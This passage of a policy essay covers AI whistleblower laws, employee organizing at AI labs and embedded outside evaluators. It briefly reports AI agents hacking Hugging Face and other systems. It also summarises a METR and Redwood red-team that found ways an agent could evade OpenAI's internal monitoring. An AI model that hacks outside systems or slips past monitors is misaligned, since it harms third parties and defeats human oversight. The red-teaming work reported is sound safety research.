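S. 1792 appears to have stalled in committee. In May 2026, Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, showed no votes on it. On 5 June, LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee as the latest action. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House companion, which does not appear to have left committee either.

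In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical terms as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, although S. 1792 already covered independent contractors. The bill still seemed open to changes on 6 October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees. As of early December, there is no public sign that Congress has enacted the amendment.

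*The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft that Representative Obernolte's office released in June 2026, includes its own whistleblower protections. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts in 2024. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, employees in California could gain federal protection but lose the state rule that companies must follow their own safety frameworks. In July a narrower House bill, the Frontier Act, adopted the draft's ideas on audits and transparency reports, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

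It is too early to judge SB 53's whistleblower section. California's attorney general does not have to start publishing annual anonymized figures on employees' reports until 2027, and no court ruling under the section appears to be public. A lack of lawsuits could mean either that companies behave well or that employees do not know or trust the law. SB 53 addresses part of Mitchell's complaint about missing information. Developers must tell covered staff about their rights, and the largest must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

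The European Union has come closest to creating the contact point Saunders wanted. In November 2025 its AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online channel where insiders can report suspected breaches anonymously. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if there is imminent danger or if earlier reports led to no adequate response.

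Whistleblower protection in Europe still depends on a breach of the law, but the AI Act imposes more duties on companies. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so cutting a test short could be illegal. The engineer in San Francisco could report it to the AI Office, but the directive operates through the national laws of EU countries and probably would not stop a Californian employer from firing the engineer.

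### Objections to broader protection

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, since a report about an unsafe model may include details that competitors would want. S. 1792 limits this risk by protecting only reports made to the government or within the company. But it does not require agencies or members of Congress to keep those reports confidential.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law. S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure, so a company could argue that an engineer who revealed trade secrets to report a danger that broke no law had acted unlawfully. Congress could prevent this by extending the 2016 immunity to reports of danger.

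Another objection is that insiders make mistakes. Saunders, testifying under oath, was wrong about the programming medal. S. 1792 would protect a mistaken report if the employee reasonably believed it. Without that protection, people would wait for proof, which might come only after the harm. Officials can also check a confidential report before it damages anyone's reputation. The bill would not protect a knowingly false report, but it sets no penalty for making one. The EU directive requires member states to penalize such reports.

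The objection that the bill's definitions are vague is harder to answer. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. That is a good defense of the phrase, but the bill protects reports of a failure to "appropriately respond" to the danger, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI testing is appropriate. An employee would need only a reasonable view of what is appropriate. Employers would find it hard to predict which internal disagreements could become federal complaints.

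### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework and the origins of the laws

Saunders and Harris both praised a broader framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had published in September 2023. It called for licenses for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, disclosure rules and liability for harm. Congress has not enacted it. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, S. 2938, which would create a federal program to test advanced AI systems.

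A year later they pressed congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that their letter cited recent hacks by swarms of AI agents. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The hearing publicized the framework, but the framework was already a year old and the latest push for it relied on newer events.

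Grassley's bill stems more clearly from OpenAI's agreements than from the hearing. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office, gave AI companies' restrictive severance agreements and NDAs as the reason for the bill. A later release from Grassley's office cited his 2024 letter to Altman as background, but not the hearing. The testimony may still have helped win support. *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024), from Whistleblower Network News, lists Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn among the senators who questioned the witnesses, and all three sponsored the bill. Blumenthal, who had raised the subject, was not an original sponsor.

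California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, an earlier bill that also contained whistleblower protections. A state senator introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before OpenAI's exit agreements became public. The legislature passed it before the Senate hearing, and Newsom vetoed it 12 days after the hearing. The EU's rules also predate the hearing, and the Whistleblower Directive predates the dispute over OpenAI's agreements.

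In September 2026, Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

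## Individual disclosure compared with collective action

The resignation that helped prompt the senators' bill appears to be that of a researcher named Coxon. Fortune (2026) reported that he called on other lab employees, including former colleagues, to follow his lead and reconsider building a technology that could cause catastrophic harm. His appeal combined two ways employees can change what an AI company does. Disclosure gives outsiders information and leaves the decision to them, while collective action pressures the company directly because employees withhold their labor or threaten to.

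### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. The threat of exit makes voice more persuasive. But if leaving is easy, the sharpest critics tend to go first, and the organization loses the people most likely to improve it.

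The Senate witnesses spoke after leaving their companies. Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith in it, fits Hirschman's scheme best. Mitchell had less choice, because Google fired her in 2021, and Toner left OpenAI's board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Hirschman expected people to keep objecting from outside when an organization's output affects everyone, because quitting does not remove them from the harm, and a former AI researcher who fears a catastrophe is in that position.

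According to Hendrix's transcript, Toner told the senators that she had heard staff at several companies say something along the lines of "please help us slow down". They wanted external rules they could point to when they were under market pressure to hurry. But the witnesses did not ask Congress for a pause or suggest that employees refuse to work.

### What one person can do

One person can make a disclosure alone. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and one leaked set of documents, led the company to abandon most of its non-disparagement terms within days. Similarly, in 2026 the Google DeepMind researcher Sofia Liguori resigned over military contracts that she said lacked adequate human oversight, and published her employment agreement, which barred staff for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports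 that the company now wants to amend the clause retroactively. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) had already described growing frustration with such restrictions in the London office.

Outsiders can also check a disclosed fact. They could read the wording of those contracts and compare Saunders's claim about the programming medal with OpenAI's published scores. A regulator who learns of a problem at one company can impose a rule on every company, so a careful company doesn't have to lose customers to a careless one.

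But disclosure has little effect unless someone with power acts on it. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, dated 22 August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) urged Governor Newsom and California's legislative leaders to enact SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the largest models publish safety protocols and protected employees who warned the state attorney general. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but that OpenAI was lobbying against a bill whose requirements it had mostly accepted in voluntary commitments. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign. He vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not they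 were used in risky settings.

The letter may have been weak as disclosure. Its list of incidents, which included the exit agreements, the early release of GPT-4 in India and a security breach, linked mostly to press reports. The two men added their judgment that OpenAI would not develop AI responsibly, but a governor can set one judgment against another more easily than he can dismiss a document. Defenders of disclosure can reply that it sometimes works late. Newsom signed the bill's successor, SB 53, a year after the veto, which shows that a veto need not be final, but there is no good evidence that the letter caused him to sign.

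Many later warnings have also been judgments. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week in February. In October David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published an essay criticizing the company's culture and calling for precautions like those in the nuclear industry, according to KLVI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Warnings like these show the public that informed people are worried, but they give a regulator little to investigate.

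Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleges that co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected safety mechanisms for the chatbot Grok and fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), the complaint argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". The wording suggests that lawyers must present a warning about danger as a warning about illegal acts, because California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegality. xAI did not immediately comment, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims.

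### Employees and corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud somewhat supports the idea that insiders catch what official monitors miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with exposing about 17% of the cases, auditors with 10% and the SEC with 7%.

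Financial rewards seemed to matter a great deal. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties after they spoke up.

These figures may not apply well to AI. Fraud has a legal definition, and investigators can usually establish afterwards whether it happened. A claim that a model is too dangerous to release is partly a forecast, and if nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether the warning was mistaken or the company was lucky. The healthcare result is also a poor guide because an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law cannot collect an award. The study could count only frauds that came to light, and *How Pervasive Is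 Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimated that about two-thirds never do. Nobody has a comparable estimate for dangerous practices at AI companies.

The companies in the study, however, were large and mostly had auditors, stock analysts and specialist regulators watching them. AI companies have had fewer people watching their safety work, so employees might account for a larger share of what the public finds out.

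### What employees can do together

Mitchell told the senators that a whistleblower is "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". Employees who organize share that risk, and they can change a company's decision before any legislature acts, as employees did at Google in 2018.

Google had agreed to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Gizmodo reported in May 2018 that nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition against the work and about a dozen were resigning. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The petitioners did not need a majority, as they made up less than 5% of a workforce of about 85,000. But they were opposing a small contract, which Google's cloud chief had told staff was worth $9 million, although the sales team hoped for much more.

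The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". This time just over 600 employees signed an open letter. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, describes how he quit after his internal campaign against the deal failed.

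Organizers can also suffer personally. Meredith Whittaker, one of the most outspoken figures in the Google protests, left in July 2019, and a colleague publicly called her "a victim of retaliation", according to Daily Maverick (2019).

The most successful use of employee leverage at an AI company was against a board meant to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors, including Toner, fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had not cited a specific safety dispute, so the letter was not simply a vote against safety. But employees did override the board that oversaw Altman, and many of them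 had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

The biggest problem with relying on organized staff is that they will press for what most of them want, and people who own equity may want rapid growth. Supporters of organizing can answer that employees with ethical concerns don't need to win over everyone, as Project Maven showed. They may need only enough colleagues who are hard to replace. That reply is reasonable for a single contract but less convincing for a company's overall pace, which affects every employee's equity and career.

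### What labor law protects

American workers already have some legal protection for organizing. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activity", or joint action for "mutual aid or protection", even where there is no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

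The law easily accommodates demands about employees' own jobs. In July 2026, Google employees delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection against layoffs, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). More than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition opposing the company's use of data from their computers to train AI, Bansal (2026) reported in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*.

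The National Labor Relations Act may not protect a protest about danger to the public. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programs but did not mention the dispute. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, declined to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The board reasoned that they had called on behalf of the residents, not about their own working conditions.

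AI engineers who walked out because a model might help someone build a biological weapon would be in much the same position as the nurses. They would have a better case if they also demanded something for themselves, such as the right to refuse dangerous projects or an end to broad NDAs. Even then, the Act could leave out senior researchers who manage teams, because it excludes supervisors. Whistleblower laws, by contrast, sometimes protect an employee who reports a public danger, but they mostly do not protect a group that stops work over it.

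DeepMind's staff in Britain are trying to make ethical objections part of their terms of employment. They want Google to restore its weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition, but the union did not ballot the wider workforce. Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which drew on a WIRED story. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that about 1,200 employees would vote soon.

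Winning the ballot might not get the organizers what they want. DeepMind argues that the union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law largely supports the company, because compulsory recognition requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. The union's power over military work would come instead from how hard DeepMind's researchers are to replace. The campaign's plans include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Some organizers told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable too.

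Organizing and whistleblowing can overlap. A Google engineer gave colleagues leaflets about the company's work for the Israeli military and urged them to unionize. He is suing over the loss of his job and claims that the leaflets and emails made him a whistleblower, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Google disputes his account.

### Why one company's staff cannot slow the industry

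A strike that slowed one company would help its competitors, at least at first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view in the industry that progress may soon need to slow but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In the Pentagon deals, for example, several of Google's competitors signed similar contracts, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered defense contractors to stop using its products.

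In July 2026 employees tried to get around this problem by acting across companies. More than 1,200 signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. As Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they were not asking any company to slow down yet.

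This was a large change from 2024, when no current OpenAI employee signed the Right to Warn letter by name. The signatories now included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A list captured on launch day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces rough estimates, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

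Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, so it is a poor test of employee leverage. Nobody threatened to stop work, and management had no demand to resist. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the signatories had understated the danger with phrases such as "may need". The blogger agreed in part but argued that a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures, including fewer from senior people. That is probably right, but it also means that the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would accept a slowdown now.

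The slowdowns in 2026 were caused by an accident and government orders rather than by resignations or petitions. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Nolan reports that federal officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that export controls led to two Anthropic models being suspended for several weeks.

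In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Employees could press their companies to join such an agreement, a more specific demand than the one in the July statement. But one OpenAI signatory of the July statement pointed out that companies that agree to limit development may face antitrust problems.

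### Outside evaluators with inside access

Outsiders can also learn what happens inside an AI company without a whistleblower or a strike. Mitchell suggested to the senators that government staff could work inside companies under NDAs to examine the technology while respecting trade secrets. Two companies adopted a private version of this idea in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

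An earlier test suggests that such access can be useful. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. The researchers also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. An employee could have reported the same gap, but would have risked their job and might not have had three weeks to document it.

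The evaluators, however, need the companies' consent and work within limits the companies have agreed to. They can criticize a release but cannot stop it. Outsiders also have to take some of their conclusions on trust. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its own models in October 2026, examples withheld from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator may also miss things that employees learn on the job, such as a manager's decision, not yet written down, to shorten a test.
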